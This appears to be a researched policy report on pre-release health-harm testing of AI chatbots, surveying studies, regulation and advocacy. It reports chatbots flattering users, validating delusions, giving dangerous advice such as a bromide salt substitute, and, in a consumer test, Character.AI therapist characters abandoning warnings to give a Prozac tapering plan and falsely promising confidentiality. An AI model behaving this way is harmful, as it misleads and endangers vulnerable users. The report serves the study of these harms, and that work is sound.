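# Duties on Generative AI Companies to Test Products for Health Harms Before Public Release

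## What does it mean to test a chatbot for health harms before release?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Its most familiar form is the chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language, and many people talk to chatbots about their health. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by William Agnew and three other researchers, reports that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used the language models behind these products for mental health purposes. Unless a particular law requires it, a company does not have to show that a chatbot is safe for users' physical or mental health before releasing it. Consumer groups, medical bodies and state attorneys general want companies to test chatbots before release.

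A health harm is an injury to a user's physical or mental health caused wholly or partly by a product's output or design. A pre-release test evaluates a product's behaviour or effects before the public can use it. These definitions do not specify which part of the product the tester examines, who judges the result or what happens if it is bad.

### How a model becomes a product

A chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict text. Its developer then trains it further. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first tunes the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals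 cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

The company then builds a product around the model. It writes system instructions, which the model receives before the user's first message and which users normally do not see. It may add filters that screen messages, a memory that carries facts about the user between conversations, and an app or website. Outside programmers usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a direct software connection that omits much of what the company has added. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction between model and product. According to the text in *AI Act Documents* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

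Further training alone can change the quality of medical answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original. Errors on a set of medical knowledge questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across all four question sets, the average rise was 7.4 points, and it reached 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. Scores on general tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed except in the smallest model, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen almost no sign of a problem. Training three of the models to sound cold did not cause the same consistent rise in errors, which makes warmth a likelier cause than retraining itself. Training can also help.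 In Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, models went along with illogical medical requests despite having the information to challenge them, but improved after targeted training.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that just telling a model to be warmer in its system instructions may also make it less accurate. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) shows one way to isolate the effect of such instructions. Its researchers ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots through their APIs. In about half, they added an instruction saying that the user was 13 to 17 years old and that the chatbot should put the teenager's safety first. They kept all other settings the same.

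Memory is harder to assess. Many assistants store short statements about a user and insert them into later conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models such statements along with questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97% of the cases that tested whether stored beliefs would make it agree with the user without good reason. That figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet the problem, because the researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that would trigger it. Other evidence is mixed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout.

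Together, these layers can make a product behave differently from the model it contains. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared models accessed through the API with the same models in the ChatGPT interface. It used 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a simulated user voiced conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the interface, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference, with more harmful behaviour in the interface. An API test would therefore have overstated the danger of ChatGPT running GPT-4o and understated the danger of ChatGPT running GPT-5. The sample was small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the human graders agreed only moderately.

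Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a gap in newer models too. They sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems and to the closest matching APIs. The APIs' accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system instructions did not reliably close the gap, so an outside tester cannot simply rebuild the product from its model. The researchers also switched memory off, which left one of the layers most likely to matter in long-term chatbot use out of the comparison.

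Updates then change the product after launch. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and saw its behaviour reverse completely. OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong or at risk. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Two days after completing the rollout, it changed the system instructions, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version. The trial with a small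 group of users is a borderline case of pre-release testing because it preceded the full launch, but members of the public were already using the update.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, suggested in an August 2026 discussion paper that evaluation cover "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" rather than the underlying model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

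### Three kinds of product and two routes to harm

Companies offer general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many uses and do not sell them for a medical purpose. California law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Other companies sell products to diagnose or treat a condition. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes UpDoc's diabetes app, which lets patients talk to a language model about their insulin while a fixed algorithm handles the dosing under a plan their own doctor defines. The FDA has also described a hypothetical prescription chatbot that would treat major depression in adults who are not in therapy.

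American device law separates these products largely by intended use, meaning the purpose the maker offers them for. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that when the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for diagnosing, treating or preventing mental health conditions, their chair set broadly available tools aside. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them a generative AI product for mental health. People's use of these products matches the legal categories only loosely. At the same meeting, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a gray area of products that companies market for other purposes but people use as mental health tools. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that vulnerable users may shift quickly from mild problems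 to crises.

Any of these products can harm a user by giving wrong medical information. A general assistant might misstate a drug interaction, and a tester can look for such errors by asking questions with known answers. A chatbot can also worsen a person's mental state over a conversation without making any false medical statements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Hundreds of such compliments may harm someone who is becoming delusional, even if a single one may be harmless.

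Finding this kind of harm requires multi-turn tests, which score whole conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) replayed histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals and found that several of the behaviours it measured became more frequent as the preceding conversation grew longer. A test of single replies would miss that increase. Companion apps encourage long conversations, but users can also have them with general assistants.

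### From a published policy to premarket authorization

People use "safety testing" to describe laws and proposals that place very different duties on companies. The table lists five possible duties, from weakest to strongest.

| Duty | What the company must do | Who judges the result | Does a bad result block release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | State how the product handles danger | Nobody judges the product; a regulator can check that the policy exists | No |
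| Document a risk assessment | Record foreseeable harms, how it evaluated them and what it did | The company, though a regulator may read the record | Not unless the law forbids release above a stated risk |
| Run specified tests | Apply a prescribed method to the product | Usually the company, by a scoring method that others set | Only if the rule sets a pass mark |
| Submit to an independent audit | Open its records or product to an outside party | The auditor, against a rule or promise | Only if release depends on a clean audit |
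| Obtain premarket authorization | Give a regulator evidence and wait for permission | The regulator | Yes |

Osier is a hypothetical companion app made by a small company. The company rents a model from a large developer, gives it a warm persona and a memory, and adds a filter for talk of suicide. It sells the app to lonely adults and does not claim that the app treats illness.

The maker of the chatbot Osier can satisfy a duty to publish a policy by posting a web page saying that Osier displays a crisis line when a user mentions suicide. The duty does not require the maker to measure how often the filter catches such messages.

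A risk assessment takes more work. Staff would list foreseeable harms, such as a manic user whose plans Osier praises or a diabetic user who asks about insulin, and record what they did about each. They might run new tests. Or they might cite the developer's published scores for the model without Osier's persona, memory or filter, then judge the remaining risk acceptable and launch.

If the duty is to run specified tests, someone other than the maker chooses the method. A rule might require twenty-turn conversations with simulated users in crisis, with the chatbot's memory switched on and clinicians as graders. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used one AI program to play the user and another to grade the conversation, but it reached the chatbots through an API. If a rule copied that arrangement, Osier's maker could comply by testing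 only the rented model, not the app. If the rule also set no pass mark, the maker could record that Osier encouraged delusions in a third of the conversations, file the result and still release the app.

An independent auditor would compare the maker's records, and perhaps the app itself, with whatever the rule requires. If the rule requires only a documented risk assessment, Osier can pass its audit and still be dangerous, because the auditor has confirmed only that the maker carried out the assessment. The Stanford brief recommends something closer to outside testing, with trusted third-party evaluators for chatbots used for mental health and access to the models for external auditors. Kirgis and colleagues use "audit" in a different sense, for an experiment that measured chatbots' behaviour and did not check whether a company had complied with a rule.

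Premarket authorization would keep Osier off the market until a regulator allowed its sale. FDA staff told the advisers that existing American rules for digital therapies without AI call for software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials. For generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) has raised the idea of benchmarking (testing on fixed cases with a scoring method) followed by clinical confirmation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that prepares such applications, lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover, including recognizing emergencies and staying reliable in long conversations. Clinical confirmation could range from a retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs to a prospective study. The maker would set its acceptance criteria in advance, and the graders would be independent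 of both the maker and the model's developer.

Osier would probably never face such a review in the United States while its maker sells it only as a companion. An advertisement saying that Osier treats depression could change that. UpDoc sells its app for a medical purpose and went through FDA review. The law firm McGuireWoods dates the app's clearance letter to 23 December 2025.

Suppose the developer of Osier's rented model now replaces it with a new version. Osier's maker has changed nothing, but its earlier test results apply to the old version of the product. A rule on pre-release testing therefore needs to define "substantial modification", an update that materially changes a product's functionality or performance and may trigger a new assessment. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA would hold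 the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that it has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in a model that another company controls.

### Law, proposal, standard and promise

How demanding a duty is doesn't determine whether anyone can enforce it. A binding law may require only a published policy, while a company may promise a test that could stop a launch. Companies must comply with binding law, although a regulator can choose not to enforce a requirement. A bill imposes no duty until legislators enact it. The FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is at an even earlier stage. The agency's page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

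Voluntary standards come from outside the company, which can ignore them. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) draws design guidelines from 43 earlier studies and applies them to Woebot, a mental health chatbot. It found that Woebot gave no statistics on the accuracy of its responses. Such a checklist cannot delay a release on its own, but a regulator could make it a requirement.

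A company promise can be stricter on paper. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, including deception and personality issues, even when user trials looked good. OpenAI still chooses the measurements and decides whether a result is bad enough to stop a launch.

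## What harms to health have been documented?

Between August 2025 and February 2026, people who believed a chatbot had harmed their own or someone else's mental health could report it through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) screened 237 responses and excluded those that were blank, duplicated or too short on detail to use. That left 185 reports, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

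Pairs of clinicians read each report and rated every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements, and the published counts include only features rated as present. By that standard, 102 reports (55.1%) described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine reports mentioned a hospital admission, 31 a lost job and 4 a death by suicide. The raters worked from brief recollections, and nobody could verify a diagnosis. Before the third rater's decisions, the pairs agreed about delusions in 70.8% of reports, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

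Relatives and friends described more serious cases. They reported a loss of insight, meaning the person could not see that something was wrong, in 60.0% of their accounts, compared with 22.1% of first-hand accounts. Someone in a delusional episode may be unable to report it, so first-hand accounts probably miss some delusions. But families may also have written in mainly about the most dramatic cases. The form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had said the AI was conscious, which may have inflated the count of the most common delusional theme. More than half of first-hand reporters (52 of 95) already had a psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives did not include a question about diagnoses.

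None of these percentages measures a user's risk, which is the number of people harmed divided by the number who used the product. The form supplied neither number. It collected reports only from people who had found the support group, blamed a chatbot and decided to write. The 55.1% would be the same if ten times as many people had used ChatGPT without trouble.

### Evidence from clinics

Clinical records avoid part of this problem, because the patients in them did not come forward to complain about a chatbot. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Their paper, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, describes 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health, most often by worsening or consolidating delusions. Other patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for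 instance to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers 73 patients with psychosis at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee whose records mentioned AI. Three raters read the patients' notes and judged that 28 had "AI psychosis", a descriptive label and not an established diagnosis. Another 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so a delusion about ChatGPT is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped to produce it. Of the patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, and the raters thought that AI had amplified an existing condition in 18. Most of these cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but many more people were using chatbots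 by then.

Individual case reports show the course of an illness more closely. Dolan (2025), in *Harrowing case report details a psychotic "resurrection" delusion*, describes a young woman whose doctors thought a chatbot had played a significant role in reinforcing her false beliefs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. The chatbot still did harm if it made the patient sicker. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, caution that media cases and lawsuits neither represent users in general nor prove cause. This caution applies to the Raine and Garcia suits over teenagers' suicides. Of the 119 articles they reviewed, only seven dealt mainly with AI psychosis.

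### What people in distress say about chatbots

People who write to a support group about harm are unlikely to dwell on benefits. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) recruited more broadly for *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveying 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in that year, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62.4%). Only 30.7% said they could not afford professional support.

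Most respondents (74.8%) found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often, while 3.0% found them harmful or destabilizing that often. Of the 107 people who put great importance on staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges, 65 said AI helped them do so often or almost every time. Helping people organize their thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most strongly correlated with their having delayed acting on such urges.

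Yet 54.0% of participants had encountered at least one of three AI behaviours that the researchers classed as harm-facilitating: encouraging or normalizing something harmful, discouraging the user from talking to other people, and reinforcing an ungrounded belief. The figure was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with them, and 19 out of 21 among those who had been in a psychiatric hospital that year. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on AI and more destabilizing experiences. How often people used AI for support did not explain who encountered the harm-facilitating behaviours.

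One bad reply in a year may do little damage, which would reconcile the 54.0% with the 3.0%. People may also not always recognize harm, since agreement with a false belief can feel like support. The survey cannot settle this because it relied on memory, measured everything at one time, and could not include anyone who had died or was too ill to take part.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten participants had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis help, but they detected no link between that suggestion and contacting a professional. Participants who had seen a chatbot suggest contacting a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. A safety test that checks only whether a crisis line appears may therefore pass replies that have little effect.

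### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress. The last column of the table applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that Platformer reported at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
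|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million weekly users for early 2026. If the percentages had held, the first figure would rise to 630,000 and the other two to 1.35 million each, but OpenAI warned that the percentages might change materially as its methods and users changed. In August 2026, Diel and colleagues still cited the 2025 estimates and noted that nobody outside the company had verified them.

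Rare events are hard to count accurately. Suppose that 500 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detection system catches 400 of them but also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, an error rate of 0.03%. The company would count 700 people and report a rate of 0.07% instead of the true 0.05%, and three in seven of the people it counted would show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that a system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

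Even a perfect count of suicidal users would measure how many people need help, not how many ChatGPT harmed. Someone may have made a plan before opening ChatGPT, and the count would be the same whether the chatbot talked that person out of it or encouraged it. To estimate harm, OpenAI would also have to know how the chatbot replied and what the user did next. OpenAI reported that an update cut replies it considered undesirable under its own guidelines by 65% to 80%, but it did not report how common such replies had been in ordinary traffic. Emotional attachment comes closer to harm, because OpenAI's definition covers attachment at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. But lonely people may have been neglecting these before they started using ChatGPT.

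### Physical injury from wrong advice

A chatbot's factual errors can also injure people. In August 2025, American doctors reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* on a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He developed bromide poisoning, with paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they did not know exactly what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it named bromide as a possible substitute without a specific health warning.

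Other accounts are less complete. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) says that ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication, but not what happened to her afterward. It also describes Character.AI bots that posed as weight-loss coaches and gave teenagers starvation diets. The report draws partly on news stories and describes its list as "necessarily anecdotal". In the Danish records, eating disorders were among the most common problems that chatbot use seemed to have worsened, so mental and physical harms can overlap.

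Laboratory studies of medical accuracy measure errors rather than injuries. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, found that warmer models made more medical errors, but their study involved no patients. For an error to injure someone, a user has to ask the question, believe the answer and act on it before a doctor, pharmacist or relative notices. More errors make injury more likely, but how much more likely depends on how often all of those steps occur. A doctor who treats the injury may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

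### Studies that follow users or assign them at random

Case reports cannot show how chatbots affect ordinary users, most of whom never come to a clinic's attention. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for conversing with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict users' well-being a year later, after adjustment for their initial well-being. People who kept up heavy use did report slightly lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and talk to chatbots more. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return for the follow-up, and their experience may have differed.

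Random assignment avoids the problem that heavy and light users differ to begin with. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, randomly assigned, with a browser extension blocking the services. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The effect was still present two weeks after the break ended. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

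Since 84.4% of the participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, the trial suggests that even practical use can replace some contact with other people. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. These results call for caution because everyone knew which group they were in, and 14% of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

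Trials that gave people a chatbot have mostly found little harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group felt a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a 183-person trial of this design found four weeks later that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot.

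Researchers have also varied the chatbot itself. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), they adjusted a model's internal activity to change how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and randomly assigned people to one of five levels. Zhao and colleagues list it among earlier studies that found limited evidence of changes in well-being. An app designed to support well-being had better results in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026). Students given the app reported more positive emotion than a control group, and their loneliness fell faster over a semester.

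These results are consistent with the case reports. An average can stay the same while a few people become seriously ill, and a trial with a few hundred participants would probably include no such cases.

### What would show that a chatbot was the cause?

Distress may lead a person to use a chatbot more. Someone entering a manic episode, for example, sleeps less and talks more, and a chatbot is available all night. Chat logs would then show a surge in use just before a hospital admission, even if the chatbot had made no difference. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the researcher Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

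Some overlap between chatbot use and psychosis would happen by coincidence. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data from RAND, a research organization, in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often begins at those ages, so many young people would have been confiding in a chatbot when they first fell ill, whether or not it contributed to their illness.

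A randomized trial would be the most direct way to separate these explanations, but for rare illnesses it would have to be very large. If 3 in 10,000 people ordinarily develop psychosis in a year and a chatbot raised this to 4 in 10,000, a year-long trial would need about 550,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Researchers also could not ethically assign people with a history of psychosis to use a product they suspected of making it worse.

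Other study designs could answer part of the question. Morrin and colleagues recommend recording people's symptoms before they start using a chatbot and following them for years. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are starting to use patients' chat logs, which can show whether a false idea appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's. Logs cannot show what a patient was already thinking but had not typed.

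Product updates offer another way to test whether flattery causes delusions. If it does, hospital admissions among ChatGPT users should have risen after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and fallen after OpenAI withdrew it. Reported harms in the Human Line data clustered in the second and third quarters of 2025, but chatbot use was also growing, and the form opened in August, when those months were easy to remember. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so the few days the update was live may have been too short a time to produce a clear change in hospital data.

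### How often does serious harm happen?

No study described here gives the share of chatbot users who suffer serious harm. The 38 Danish patients make up 0.07% of the 54,000 whose records the researchers searched, which matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. The 54,000 include patients who had never used a chatbot, and the count of 38 leaves out anyone whose chatbot use did not come up in an appointment. PsyPost points out that doctors in the Danish system do not routinely ask about it. Some of the 38 might also have become worse without a chatbot.

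Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, believes it shows only "the tip of the iceberg". The Vanderbilt researchers found 28 cases of AI psychosis in 40 months of records and call it "infrequent but real". Both could be right. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users came to serious harm, that would be 8,000 people, spread across so many hospitals worldwide that few doctors would see more than one.

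## Who is calling for tests before release, and what do they want?

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter and mislead their users. The Attorneys General (2025) relied on individual cases, mostly from news reports and lawsuits, rather than waiting for a reliable estimate of how often chatbots cause serious harm. The cases were six deaths, incidents of domestic violence, hospital admissions for psychosis, and the bromide poisoning that doctors had reported that August.

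The letter went to 13 makers of general assistants and companion apps: Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. California's attorney general did not sign, although 11 of the companies have their listed addresses in the state.

### What the attorneys general asked for

Of the letter's 16 demands, the closest to a testing duty is that companies perform "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before offering a model to the public, to ensure that it does not produce potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. The attorneys general use "delusional" to mean any output that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. A wrong drug dose and a declaration of love would both count. No current model avoids every false statement, so what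 the demand requires depends largely on the meaning of "potentially harmful", which the letter does not define.

The attorneys general asked companies to recall a product if they cannot stem its dangerous outputs. For an online chatbot, a recall could mean restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The attorneys general did not set a pass mark for the tests or explicitly say that a company must hold back a model that fails.

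In addition to the companies' own tests, the attorneys general want academics and civil society groups to be able to evaluate systems before release "without retaliation" and to publish their findings without the company's approval. They also want independent audits that state and federal regulators can review, and regular child-safety assessments that companies share with the auditors and regulators. Companies would publish their own safety results before each rollout.

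The attorneys general also want companies to keep revenue goals out of decisions about model safety and to name executives who are accountable for sycophantic and delusional outputs. In their letter, they link these outputs to training that gives too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. After release, they want companies to keep a public log of incidents and notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs.

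The attorneys general could not create a legal duty by sending a letter, but they argued that their existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices, warnings and children's privacy may already cover these outputs. A company that ignored the letter therefore risked a lawsuit over harm its chatbot caused users, but no penalty for skipping a test.

The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the four who led the coalition, asked the companies to arrange meetings and commit to the changes by 16 January 2026. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* collected the first reactions. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond. No company accepted or rejected the demand for tests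 before release in these statements.

Ten months later, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the letter. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. OpenAI said it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

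### Five therapist bots and one invented patient

Two consumer organizations, U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, ran their own test in support of similar demands. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) describes how they tested the way popular "therapist" characters on Character.AI respond to someone unhappy with psychiatric medication. Members of the public create these characters. The five tested, four therapists and a psychiatrist, each had between 1.3 million and 7.3 million interactions.

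One researcher played the same invented patient with all five characters. The patient was an adult with anxiety and depression whose psychiatrist had recently switched them from Lexapro to Prozac. They felt numb and distrusted the psychiatrist. The researcher had one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, using the platform's default model and working from a list of feelings to express, not a fixed script.

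Two of the five characters eventually gave the patient a plan for coming off Prozac. When the patient first raised the idea with one of the therapist characters, at the 48th message, it urged caution and asked whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later, it praised the patient's bravery. At around the 97th message, it proposed cutting the dose by 20% and holding it there for about a week before the next cut. When the patient then mentioned that the psychiatrist thought Prozac was helping, the character said, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

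The psychiatrist character opposed quitting for longer. At the 56th message it firmly discouraged quitting, and about 35 messages later it was still steering the patient towards a real psychiatrist. It came to support quitting at about the 149th message. A test that ended with each character's first answer about quitting would have recorded two sensible replies.

All five characters also claimed that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI's terms let the company use and share what people type.

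Hengesbach and Winters did not present this test as a comprehensive review, and it can't establish a failure rate. Even if the five characters were a random sample of Character.AI's therapist characters, two failures would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The researcher, posing as a patient, also pushed, and was thanking the psychiatrist character for the strength to come off Prozac by the time it gave way. Another tester might have let the subject drop, but real patients who want to stop their medication push too. The test shows that an ordinary, unhappy user could talk a widely used character out of its own warnings without technical tricks.

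Character.AI's defence rests largely on its rules and labels. It forbids characters that give medical advice, and it displayed a notice that the therapist was not a real person or a licensed professional. The notice disappeared once the conversation started, but an instruction to treat everything as fiction stayed at the bottom of the screen. The company had also barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, but that would not have helped this patient, who was an adult.

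Hengesbach and Winters argue that companies should have to prove chatbots are safe before releasing them to the public. They recommend milder rules to lawmakers, who would require safety testing and transparency about the tests and their metrics, and hold chatbots to the same liability rules as stoves and other consumer products. They don't specify which tests companies should use, what counts as passing, or who would judge the proof. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* also calls on state legislatures to take up its model chatbot bill.

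Their test also raises a practical problem for any such law, because Character.AI did not write the five therapists. To test such characters in advance, the company would have to either check each new one before publication or test its underlying model in a range of therapist roles and accept that users will invent others.

### What psychologists, doctors and academics want

The professional bodies start from the fact that people use chatbots for purposes other than those companies sell them for. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) tells the public not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. It finds some evidence that apps built for mental health are beneficial, but too few large, high-quality trials of them. It also notes that the favourable studies did not cover general-purpose chatbots.

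The psychologists want federal policymakers to write evidence-based standards for each category of tool that people use for mental health, "regardless of intent", so a general assistant would be covered even if its maker disclaimed any medical purpose. They also want products that now fall outside FDA oversight to be assessed for safety and validity, possibly by a new body or by several agencies working together. They come closest to calling for a pre-release test when they ask researchers to define the conditions a chatbot "must meet to be deployed". Such a test would need those conditions as its standard, and the request implies that nobody has defined them yet. The psychologists do not specify a test or say outright that it must come before release.

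In April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote to the leaders of three congressional caucuses on AI and digital health. According to its summary of the letters, *AMA urges Congress to strengthen safeguards for AI chatbots*, the AMA asked Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions "without appropriate regulatory review". Companies would then need a regulator's approval before offering those functions. The AMA also wants agencies to clarify when an AI tool counts as a medical device, and it wants developers to monitor safety continuously and report adverse events.

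In *AI chatbots and mental health*, an article for the AMA's news service, Henry describes the same boundary without the exception for reviewed products, and gives recommending medication as an example of what chatbots should not do. The exception matters to a company deciding whether to develop a treatment chatbot. The version that includes it fits the AMA's position better, because the AMA told Congress that well-designed, purpose-built tools could be valuable. The AMA also wants age-appropriate testing and validation for children and adolescents.

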